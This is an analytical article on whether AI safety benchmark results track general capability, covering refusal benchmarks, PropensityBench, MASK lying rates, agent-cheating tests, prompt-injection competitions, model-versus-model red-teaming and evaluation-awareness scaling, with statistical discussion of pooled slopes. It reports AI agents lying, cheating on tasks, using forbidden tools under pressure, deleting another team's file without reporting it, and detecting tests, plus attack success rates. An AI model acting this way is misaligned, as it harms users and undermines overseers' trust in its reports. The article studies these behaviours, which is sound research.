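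Desai and colleagues also analysed answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a statistical model that gives each AI system one ability score with a model that gives it two. They measured how well each model predicted answers not used to fit it, using AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher predicted probability of being right than a wrong one. The second score raised AUC by 0.012 both for pairs of capability benchmarks and for pairs of one ethics and one capability benchmark. On this evidence, the ethics tests are no more distinct from capability tests than capability tests are from one another.

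Refusal benchmarks do not mostly track general capability. Models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores for refusing dangerous requests and scores for answering harmless ones had a correlation of −0.42. For refusal, using two separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062. OR-Bench was much closer to other tests of excessive refusal than to tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

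The low correlation between refusal and capability benchmarks may partly reflect differences in format and marking. Most refusal tests let the model write freely and have another model judge the answer, while most capability tests are multiple choice or have one correct answer. Whether two benchmarks both used a model as judge predicted their correlation better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. One multiple-choice refusal test also grouped with the other multiple-choice tests.

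Even if a bias benchmark's scores are unrelated to capability, we still need to check that it measures bias. Two benchmarks that both measure gender bias should rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's gender score correlated more strongly with its own race score than with another benchmark's gender score, by an average of 0.72. Each benchmark may therefore be measuring something peculiar to its own design.

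Desai and colleagues tested their nine main results separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight held in both halves. The ninth, for OR-Bench, had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant with half as many models. The general pattern therefore does not depend on the older, weaker models.

### Who reports the correlation

Ren and colleagues recommended that developers report the capability correlation of every new safety benchmark, and some now do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings. Calculating the correlation takes little computing for anyone who can reuse existing results. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to collect their results,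 but they have released the data, so the developer of a new benchmark only has to run it on some of the same models.

AI companies have been slower to change what they report. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting scores on answerable BBQ questions as a safety result, even though the benchmark's creators had included those questions only for comparison. Desai and colleagues found that overall BBQ accuracy, which averages the two kinds of question, still tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

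## Does capability predict misbehaviour and resistance to attack?

General capability usually predicts poorly how often a model misbehaves or how often attacks on it succeed. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that compared models from different developers mostly found weak correlations, and some equally capable models behaved very differently. But several of these studies covered only 10 to 13 models, too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. Capability predicts the outcome much better when one model attacks another, and the more capable model tends to win.

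### Misbehaviour

*PropensityBench* tests whether AI agents will use a harmful tool when the safe one fails. The agent gets a task, two tools for completing it, and a warning not to use the harmful one. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or a shortage of money. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at any point. The harmful tool needs no inputs, so a weak model can use it as easily as a strong one.

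The scores of the 12 models ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings, and concluded that capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity. They give no confidence interval, but the standard approximation for 12 models gives a 95% interval of about −0.50 to 0.64, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction.

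A model's developer seems to matter more. Google's three models scored between 68% and 79%, while OpenAI's four scored between 11% and 46%. Predicting each model's score from its developer's average accounts for 71% of the variance, though five averages fitted to 12 random numbers would account for about 36%. Alibaba's two Qwen models scored 23% and 75%, so the developer alone is not enough to predict a model's score either.

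The results also depend on the test conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the harmful tool in 3.7% of scenarios without pressure and 77.8% under pressure. For GPT-4o, the figures were 4.7% and 46.1%. Giving the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warning still described the consequences. The same 12 models could therefore have produced a different correlation under different conditions.

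Lying is more strongly related to scale, though partly because of how researchers count lies. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to measure honesty separately from knowledge, which TruthfulQA does not do. They ask a model a factual question several times in neutral terms to find out what it believes. They then give it a reason to say something else, for example by asking it to write a press statement. They count it as a lie if the model contradicts its own belief, even if that belief was wrong.

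Across 27 models from five developers, those trained with more compute tended to be more factually accurate but also to lie more often. Training compute had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with factual accuracy (approximate 95% interval 0.74 to 0.94) and −0.60 with honesty (−0.80 to −0.28). Chance is unlikely to explain either result.

The scoring rule could explain part of the −0.60 correlation between scale and honesty. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of all questions on which the model lied. A model that answers the neutral questions inconsistently has no belief to contradict, so it cannot lie. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 40% of the questions and a large one on 90%, and both lie half the time when they have a belief. The small model lies on 20% of the questions and gets an honesty score of 80%, while the large one lies on 45% and gets 55%, although both are equally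 inclined to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that larger models give consistent answers more often, so the correlation probably exaggerates how much the inclination to lie grows with scale.

Leading models also differ widely in how often they lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 27% of the questions and Grok 2 on 63%. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues think the higher honesty scores come from developers' design decisions and fine-tuning, not only from capabilities gained in pretraining.

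The range is even wider for cheating on tasks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

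Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so models from the same developer can differ widely. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

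Capability may still affect these rates. Google's Flash models are smaller and cheaper than its others, so Gemini 4 Neon is probably the stronger of the two, and some of the lowest rates belong to the most capable models available. Correlating the 20 rates with a capability score might well show that stronger models cheat less. The reason would still be unclear, because the companies with the strongest models may also have done the most to train them not to cheat.

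The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to search each run of its hacking challenges for actions that broke the rules. All five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested tried to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The rates do not fall steadily from one OpenAI version to the next. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60, but differences this small could be due to chance.

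According to the same report, the institute believes that cheating depends heavily on developers' training techniques, not just on capability. Its five models are too few to settle the question, because a correlation across five models has to be stronger than 0.88 to be statistically significant.

### Resistance to attack

Agents that read emails, web pages and files are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that the agent then follows. Two public competitions offered prizes for making AI agents break their rules, and hid the models' names from entrants.

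*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded against every model. The researchers compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but there was little consistent pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

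*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the successor, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

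Across 13 models, the correlation between attack success and GPQA scores was −0.31 (approximate 95% interval −0.74 to 0.29, *p* = 0.3). If capability and vulnerability were unrelated, a sample of this size would still show a correlation at least this far from zero about 30% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the model family and its training recipe than on capability. One reason is that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

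That pair shows that something besides GPQA score matters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro may also make the relationship between GPQA score and attack success look weaker than it is. It has a high GPQA score and the highest attack success rate, and in a sample of 13, one such model can move the correlation much closer to zero. It was less of an outlier in a second test, in which Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them on all the models. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and only 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5.

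The capability scores may also not match the models as tested. The organisers switched off extended thinking for most of the models, but took the GPQA scores from other sources. If some of those scores came from runs with thinking switched on, they overstate what those models could do in the competition. Such mismatches add noise to the capability scores, which tends to weaken the correlation.

Agents also have to cope with ordinary mistakes, such as an outdated policy document or a missing figure. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work such as investment banking, and Toolathlon covers the use of software tools. They then repeated every task 12 times, each time removing something, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error. On average, the models scored 22% lower on the altered APEX-Agents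 tasks than on the originals, and 26% lower on the altered Toolathlon tasks.

Xu and colleagues compared these drops with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Their published scores give Spearman correlations between capability and robustness of about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon, and neither is statistically significant. Two DeepSeek models one point apart on the index lost 4.4% and 46.6% of their scores on APEX-Agents.

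Some of these drops are very imprecise. Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High solved only 4 of the 25 unaltered Toolathlon tasks (16%) and scored 8.3% on the altered ones, a relative drop of 48%. If it had solved one more unaltered task, the drop would have been 58%, and with one fewer it would have been 31%. The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks also correlate at only about 0.05. No single capability score can predict both measures of robustness well when they are so weakly correlated, whether because of noise or because robustness really differs between kinds of work.

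### A weak relationship or too few models?

The correlations in the table are signed so that a positive number means more capable models behaved more safely or more robustly. The intervals use the standard approximation, which treats the models as independent and so probably understates the uncertainty.

| Study | Models | Capability measure | Behaviour | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
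| *PropensityBench* | 12 | Chatbot Arena rating | Avoiding a harmful tool | 0.10 | −0.50 to 0.64 |
| Ren, Agarwal and colleagues | 27 | Training compute | Not lying | −0.60 | −0.80 to −0.28 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 | GPQA Diamond | Resisting prompt injection | 0.31 | −0.29 to 0.74 |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 | Artificial Analysis index | Coping with disturbances, APEX-Agents | 0.30 | −0.41 to 0.78 |
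| Xu and colleagues | 10 | Artificial Analysis index | Coping with disturbances, Toolathlon | 0.36 | −0.35 to 0.81 |

Only the interval for lying excludes zero. The others all extend above 0.6, so they are too wide to show that those correlations are small. With 12 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than half the time.

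*PropensityBench* rules out a very strong relationship. Even a correlation of 0.64, the top of its interval, would mean that capability accounts for only about 40% of the variance in the scores. By comparison, compute had a correlation of 0.87 with factual accuracy in the MASK data. The intervals for *AgentPerturb* reach about 0.8, so that study cannot rule out a relationship nearly as strong as the one between compute and accuracy.

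Pairs of equally capable models provide a different kind of evidence. The Gemini and Kimi figures come from thousands of attempts on each model, so the gap between them is not just luck, and adding more models would not remove it. The gap shows that capability alone does not determine how a model behaves. Capability may still have an effect, because a behaviour that depended on both capability and training recipe would also produce such gaps.

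Testing models with a narrow range of ability also weakens any correlation with ability. All 13 models in the prompt-injection competition were recent and fairly strong. The 12 models in *PropensityBench* range more widely, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to o3, so a narrow range is less likely to explain its weak correlation.

### When one model attacks another

Capability is a much better predictor in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings, with 29 models as targets. The attacker wrote messages meant to persuade the target to produce harmful content, using four published methods that imitate human attackers. It had up to 25 attempts at each harmful request, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked. The researchers had first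 retrained the attacking models so that they would not refuse to take part.

They measured the capability of both models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning. To compare the two, they converted each score to log-odds:

log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

capability gap = log-odds(attacker's score) − log-odds(target's score)

The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable and negative when the target is. For each target, they then fitted a straight line to the results from all its attackers:

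log-odds(attack success rate) = *k* × capability gap + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much attack success rises as the attacker becomes more capable, and *b* sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. A target that is harder to persuade has a lower *b*. The line becomes a logistic curve when log-odds are converted back to probabilities.

For the typical target, *k* was 1.73 and *b* was −0.79. If both models have the same MMLU-Pro score, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is σ(−0.79), or about 31%. If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, the log-odds are 0.41 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.98 and the predicted success rate is about 8%. If the two models swap roles, the predicted success rate is about 71%.

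Panfilov and colleagues used this line to forecast how often human attackers will succeed against future models. They assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The line then gives a 31% success rate against a target with the same score, 11% against one that scores 95% and 2% against one that scores 98%. They conclude that human testers will become less effective at finding weaknesses as models surpass humans in capability, and that automated testing will have to take over.

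The direction of the forecast is plausible, but the numbers depend heavily on scores near the top of the test. Log-odds stretch the scale there, so a rise from 95% to 98% cuts the predicted success rate by four-fifths. A few faulty questions could keep every model below 98%, however capable it became. An exam score is also a crude measure of how well a person can persuade models, and people learn from one another's successes in ways that the four automated methods do not.

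Someone who keeps trying can still break a model that resists most attacks. In the 2026 competition, only 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a weak model specially trained to attack other models could do much better than its MMLU-Pro score suggests.

The average fitted curve for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for Google's and OpenAI's closed reasoning models, which the researchers had kept out of the fit. But those models were all more capable than any of the attackers, so this comparison tests only the lower part of the curve, where attacks mostly fail. It provides little evidence about how a strong attacker would do against a weak target.

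### Why some behaviours follow capability

Abilities tend to rise together, while propensities depend more on each developer's choices, and this difference can explain most of these results. Attacking another model is largely a test of skill, so success at it should follow general capability more closely than lying or cheating does. An attacker's success rate, averaged over all the targets, correlated with its MMLU-Pro score at more than 0.84.

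Panfilov and colleagues' design also removes much of the variation that developers' choices would otherwise cause. Retraining the attackers removed their tendency to refuse to attack, and each target has its own line, so *b* accounts for how strongly its developer trained it to refuse. A single line for all the targets would have fit the data worse, because the curve for Llama 3 lies to the right of the one for Qwen2.5. An attacker needs a bigger advantage over Llama 3 than over Qwen2.5 to succeed equally often.

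The four earliest Llama models in the study also support the explanation. They resisted attacks much better than their MMLU-Pro scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to safety training, since the Llama 2 models are known to refuse even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

However, Panfilov and colleagues also found a close relationship where the explanation predicts a loose one. They compared each target's MMLU-Pro score with the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it. A curve fitted to these data accounted for 83% of the variation in success rate, although the targets came from several developers with different approaches to safety. This figure excludes the four early Llama models, which were the clearest exceptions, but a relationship this close among the remaining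 25 models is unlikely to be chance.

The sample may explain why the link is so much stronger than in the competitions. The targets covered a far wider range of ability, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to o3. The best attacker scored only about 62% on MMLU-Pro, so no attacker was as capable as the strongest targets, whereas in the competitions skilled people attacked strong models. The more capable targets were also mostly newer, so part of the link may reflect better safety training.

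Resisting persuasion probably takes some skill too, because a model has to recognise what an attacker is trying to do. Resistance would then depend on both ability and propensity. Capability should predict resistance well when the models differ mainly in ability, and poorly when they differ mainly in how their developers trained them.

The MASK result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Lying is a propensity, yet honesty correlated more strongly with compute than any other behaviour in the table did with capability. Counting inconsistent answers as honest may account for much of this. Developers also may not yet have trained their models much against this kind of lying, in which case it would have changed as a side effect of other training. More capable models are better at following instructions, and in many of these scenarios that means writing the false statement. A propensity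 could follow capability quite closely until developers start to train it deliberately.

*AgentPerturb* is an exception in the other direction. Noticing that a document is out of date or asking for a missing figure looks like a skill, so the explanation implies a strong relationship with capability, but the observed one is weak. With ten models and such noisy scores, this is only mild evidence against the explanation. Propensity may also play a part. Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the original task and failed on the altered one. In 27, the agent never remarked that any value or answer might be wrong. The model may have been unable to spot the errors, or it may not have had the habit of checking, which depends more on how its developer trained it.

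Test results can also make a propensity appear to vary with capability when it does not. If more capable models are better at recognising a test and behave well because they have recognised it, their scores will improve with capability even if their behaviour in ordinary use stays the same.

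## What does pooling hide about the trend inside each family?

Pooling can hide the steepness and even the direction of the trend inside each family. A line fitted to all the models at once mixes differences between bigger and smaller models in the same family with differences between family averages. If the developers with the most capable models also do the most safety training, the pooled line can show unsafe behaviour falling with capability even when it rises in every family.

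### One slope made of two

This invented example has three families of three models each. The unsafe-action rate is the share of test scenarios in which a model does something harmful.

| Family | Capability scores | Unsafe-action rates | Average capability | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 30%, 34%, 38% | 2 | 34% |
| Second | 3, 4, 5 | 20%, 24%, 28% | 4 | 24% |
| Third | 5, 6, 7 | 10%, 14%, 18% | 6 | 14% |

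Within each family, the rate rises by 4 percentage points per unit of capability, so the within-family slope is 4. From one family to the next, average capability rises by 2 units and the average rate falls by 10 points, so the between-family slope is −5. The best-fitting line through all nine models has a slope of −3.2, and someone who saw only that line would conclude that more capable models are safer. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), the name dates from 1972 and refers to a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson.

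The figure of −3.2 follows from a short piece of algebra. The slope of a least-squares line is:

slope = *S*_xy / *S*_xx

Here *x* is capability and *y* is behaviour. *S*_xx adds up the squared distances of the models' capabilities from the overall average. *S*_xy adds up each model's distance in capability multiplied by its distance in behaviour. Every distance has two parts:

distance from the overall average = distance from the family's average + the family average's distance from the overall average

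Within a family, the distances from the family's average add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel when the two parts are multiplied out. Each sum then splits into a within-family part *W* and a between-family part *B*:

pooled slope = (*W*_xy + *B*_xy) / (*W*_xx + *B*_xx)

The within-family slope is *W*_xy / *W*_xx, and the between-family slope is *B*_xy / *B*_xx. If λ stands for *W*_xx / (*W*_xx + *B*_xx), the within-family share of the variance in capability, then:

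pooled slope = λ · (within-family slope) + (1 − λ) · (between-family slope)

In the example, each family contributes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 to *W*_xx, for a total of 6. The family averages lie 2, 0 and 2 units from the overall average of 4, and each family has three models, so *B*_xx is 3 × (4 + 0 + 4) = 24. That makes λ = 6/30 = 0.2, and the pooled slope is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−5) = −3.2. The identity is exact for a straight line with one capability score. It is only approximate for a logistic curve, which mixes the two slopes in a similar way.

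Suppose the third developer releases a new model with a capability of 8. The pooled line passes through the overall averages (capability 4, rate 24%), so it predicts a rate of 24 − 3.2 × 4 = 11.2%. The family's own rates rise from 10% to 14% to 18%, and continuing that line gives 22%, about twice the pooled forecast. The pooled line also predicts that the new model will be safer than the developer's most capable current model, while the family's trend predicts that it will be less safe.

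The pooled line gives the best straight-line guess for a model from the same mix of families when only its capability is known. But people usually want to know what happens when a developer scales up (+4 per unit), or how the makers of stronger models compare with the makers of weaker ones (−5 per unit), and the pooled slope of −3.2 measures neither.

The value of λ depends on which models the researcher chose. With the same two slopes, a sample with λ = 5/9 would have a pooled slope of zero. A researcher could produce such a sample by choosing families that each cover a wider range of capability and whose averages lie closer together. The weak correlations between capability and misbehaviour in studies such as *PropensityBench* therefore don't rule out a trend inside each family, since opposite trends within and between families could have cancelled out.

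The within-family slope can hide differences too, because it is a weighted average of the families' slopes. Each family's weight is proportional to its contribution to *W*_xx. If two families have the same number of models but one covers twice the range of capability, that family's slope gets four times the weight. A family with only one model gets no weight. If behaviour gets worse with capability in one family and better in another, the average may not describe either family.

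### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If it grows with size, safety tests become less trustworthy as models become more powerful. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that it grows with size along a single curve shared by several model families.

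Chaudhary and colleagues looked for awareness of being tested in the models' activations, the numbers each layer produces as a model reads a prompt. They took 203 synthetic examples that contrast testing with deployment, averaged the activations for each side, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, called a linear probe, is a direction in the space of activations that should separate tests from ordinary use. They then scored 400 prompts from a different dataset by how far the prompts' activations lay along that direction.

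They measured success by AUROC (also called AUC), which is 0.5 for a probe that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart and 1 for a probe that always ranks them correctly. For each model, they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 and plotted that distance against parameter count. The distance rose with size, and they called the trend a power law but gave no exponent or measure of fit. They concluded that size matters more than family and that the trend could be used to forecast the behaviour of larger models.

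They describe a sample of 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but they name only ten models in those families: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS. The 15 may include models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which they also tested but left out of the main analysis. Evaluation awareness did not rise with size in the Qwen models.

Chaudhary and colleagues justified leaving Qwen out by citing reports that its models had seen benchmark questions during training. But the abstract of their blog post about the study still names Qwen and Llama as the families they would examine, so they probably excluded Qwen after the project began. They kept Gemma 3 27B, which departed from its family's trend. Its strongest signal came from layer 3, and the largest Qwen model's similarly came from layer 2.

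Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same kind of probe and the same two datasets on 11 models. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Highest AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
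| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 | 56%, 49%, 48%, 59%, 62%, 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 | 77%, 61%, 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 | 51%, 52% |

AUROC rises and falls irregularly within Qwen 2.5 and declines steadily within Gemma 2. With 400 prompts, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.05, so some of the variation in Qwen may be noise, but Gemma's fall of 0.17 is too large to be noise. Manek concludes that no simple power law holds across families.

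The two studies share only one model family, Qwen 2.5, and both found that awareness does not rise steadily with size in that family. Chaudhary and colleagues' main sample contained Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, while Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Their measures also differ slightly. A layer with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the prompts well but ranks them the wrong way round. Chaudhary and colleagues would count it as 0.3 from chance, but Manek, who took the highest AUROC, would ignore it.

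Manek attributes the disagreement to Chaudhary and colleagues having only one or two sizes per family. That is true of three of their families, but they had five sizes of Gemma 3. If *x* is the base-10 logarithm of parameter count, λ in the slope identity is about 0.71 for the ten models they name, and Gemma 3 supplies about four-fifths of the within-family variance. A straight line through those models would therefore mostly reflect trends inside families, especially Gemma 3.

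The same calculation for Manek's 11 models gives λ = 0.85. For each tenfold increase in size, AUROC falls by 0.05 within families, by 0.18 between them and by 0.07 in the pooled data. Since AUROC falls even in the pooled data, pooling alone can't explain why one study found a rise and the other did not. The choice of families probably explains more of the difference. Manek's data don't establish a general decline either, because a pooled correlation of −0.55 is not statistically significant with 11 models.

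Leaving out Qwen could have made a large difference. Manek's AUROC figures for Qwen 2.5 are almost flat overall, with a slope of −0.01 per tenfold increase in size. If Chaudhary and colleagues had added six Qwen models of the same sizes, with an equally flat trend, their average within-family slope would have been about 40% smaller.

Manek also tested the reason for excluding Qwen, a concern about memorisation that came from research on mathematics benchmarks. In one test, each model received the first 60% of a question from the awareness dataset and had to continue it. A model that had memorised the question should reproduce the rest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, all 11 models scored between 0.11 and 0.16, and Qwen did not stand out. In the other test, the dataset's text was less predictable to every model than similar text from the same source, although memorised text should be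 more predictable. These results make simple memorisation unlikely, but they can't rule out that some models were trained on a lot of text about AI testing in general.

An average over families can hide opposite trends within them. When the models answer directly, accuracy rises by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in size in Qwen 2.5 but falls by about 23 points in Gemma 2. The average of the two, weighted as in the slope identity, is about −2 points, which looks like no trend.

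Qwen's accuracy also rises while its AUROC stays flat, so the trend depends on how awareness is measured. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the same problem across 37 open models, where different measures of awareness mostly did not correlate with one another. One exception was that models whose behaviour showed better test detection were less swayed by the framing of harmful requests, with a strong correlation of −0.79 (−0.77 after controlling for model size).

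The pooled result has still influenced later work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) cites Chaudhary and colleagues as a reason to think the problem is unlikely to lessen.

### Do stronger models resist attacks better?

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train models to resist prompt injection. An appendix examines how vulnerability changes with capability in models without such a defence. It compares three of Meta's models, listed here from weakest to strongest at following instructions: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks succeeded most often against Llama 3.3 70B on every benchmark in the comparison. A likely reason is that a model that is better at following its user's instructions is also better at following an attacker's.

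Chen and colleagues would have preferred to train several sizes with one complete recipe, but they couldn't afford to. They call the comparison a proxy study and assume that Meta's post-training was similar for all three models. That is a strong assumption, particularly for the two 70B models, which have the same number of parameters. Any difference between those two must come from something other than size, and post-training is the obvious candidate.

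Two undefended Qwen models in the same paper show the same pattern. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time against Qwen3 4B and 26.7% of the time against the larger and newer Qwen3.6 27B. Differences in competence may explain part of the gap. Without any attack, the small model completed 43% of its tasks and the large one 90%. An agent that often fails to use its tools properly will also fail to carry out many of the attacker's instructions.

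Across developers, the trend can run the other way. On InjecAgent, another test of tool-using agents, attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time against the undefended Llama 3.3 70B, 0.5% against GPT-5 and 0.2% against Gemini 3 Pro. The last two score about 20 points higher than Llama on MMLU-Pro. As in the invented example, vulnerability seems to rise with capability inside a family and fall between families. But Chen and colleagues warn that the commercial models are complete systems that may include defences outside the model itself. The pattern isn't universal either. On SEP, which hides instructions in ordinary text, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (52.6%) than against GPT-4o (37.4%).

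*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested far more models. It hid malicious instructions in the files, program output and other material that agents come across while working at a command line. The 26,220 attacks on 19 models without added defences had success rates between 3.2% and 41.9%. The correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro scores was −0.28, close to the −0.31 that Dziemian and colleagues found with GPQA. With the 16 models that Nguyen and colleagues plotted, the 95% interval for the −0.28 correlation runs from about −0.68 to 0.25.

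Three pairs of open models show what that correlation leaves out.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 29.9% (3B) | 22.0% (8B) |
| Gemma 3 | 18.7% (12B) | 13.8% (27B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 20.9% (14B) | 25.7% (32B) |

Attack success falls with size in two families and rises in the third. Each figure comes from more than 1,600 attacks, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The Llama pair, which mixes releases 3.2 and 3.1, seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, but it covers a lower range of sizes. On a separate set of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues measured 25.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, a difference that could be due to chance. Vulnerability might fall between 3B and 8B and then rise again, but two sizes per family are too few to show this.

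Nguyen and colleagues also compared trends within and between groups where each group is the set of runs by a single model instead of a family of models. Models that took more steps to finish their tasks when nobody was attacking them tended to be compromised more often, with a correlation of about 0.50. Among the runs of any one model, the correlation was about zero. The correlation within models gives no reason to expect that limiting an agent's steps would protect it, even though the correlation across models might suggest so. Nguyen and colleagues point out that neither correlation can show cause and effect.

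### What pushes families apart

The between-family slope reflects both capability and everything else that differs between developers. The directions below are for the slope of unsafe behaviour against capability, so anything that lowers the slope makes capability look safer than it is.

Safety training lowers the pooled slope if the developers of the strongest models do the most of it, as in the invented example, and raises the slope if the weaker models had more. The early Llama models in Panfilov and colleagues' study were weak but unusually hard to attack, so including them makes resistance look less closely tied to capability. The within-family slope is mostly unaffected if every size in a family gets the same safety training, but it also falls if the developer gives its largest model the most.

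Release date usually lowers the pooled slope too, because the more capable models tend to be newer and to have had more safety work. It could raise the slope for evaluation awareness, because newer training data probably contain more writing about how people test AI. Developers often release all the sizes of a family at about the same time, so date affects the within-family slope much less. Date has more effect when researchers treat successive releases, such as Llama 3.1 and 3.3, as one family.

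Test settings can raise or lower the slope. A spending limit lowers it, because capable models tend to cost more to run and so are more likely to be cut short. Nguyen and colleagues limited each run to between $1 and $3, depending on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in the study, 3.2%, but they warn against reading this as robustness because the limit had cut its runs short. A task that is too hard for weak models raises the slope, because they fail before they can do any harm.

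The software around a model also affects the results. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22% succeeded again. Chaudhary and colleagues found a much stronger awareness signal in GPT-OSS 20B with its default chat template (the standard layout for messages) than with two alternatives. If a researcher uses an unsuitable template for one family, that whole family moves up or down on the plot.

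Changing the prompt can reverse the trend inside a family, so comparing families separately does not rule out prompt effects. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) tested four families on questions that contain a negation. Larger models did worse in three of the families when the prompt contained only the question, but better in all four when it also included worked examples with reasoning.

Contamination inflates a model's capability score and so moves the model to the right on the plot. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, found evidence that contamination is common. After accounting for differences in difficulty, GPT-3 models and several open models did better on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones.

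The direction of the bias depends on which family is contaminated. In the invented example, adding 2 points to every capability score in the third family changes the pooled slope from −3.2 to −2.5, while adding 4 points to every score in the first family changes it to +1.7. The within-family slope stays at 4 both times, because an equal shift doesn't change the differences between scores in a family. But if larger models memorise more of the leaked questions, their scores rise more than the smaller models' scores, and the within-family slope gets flatter.

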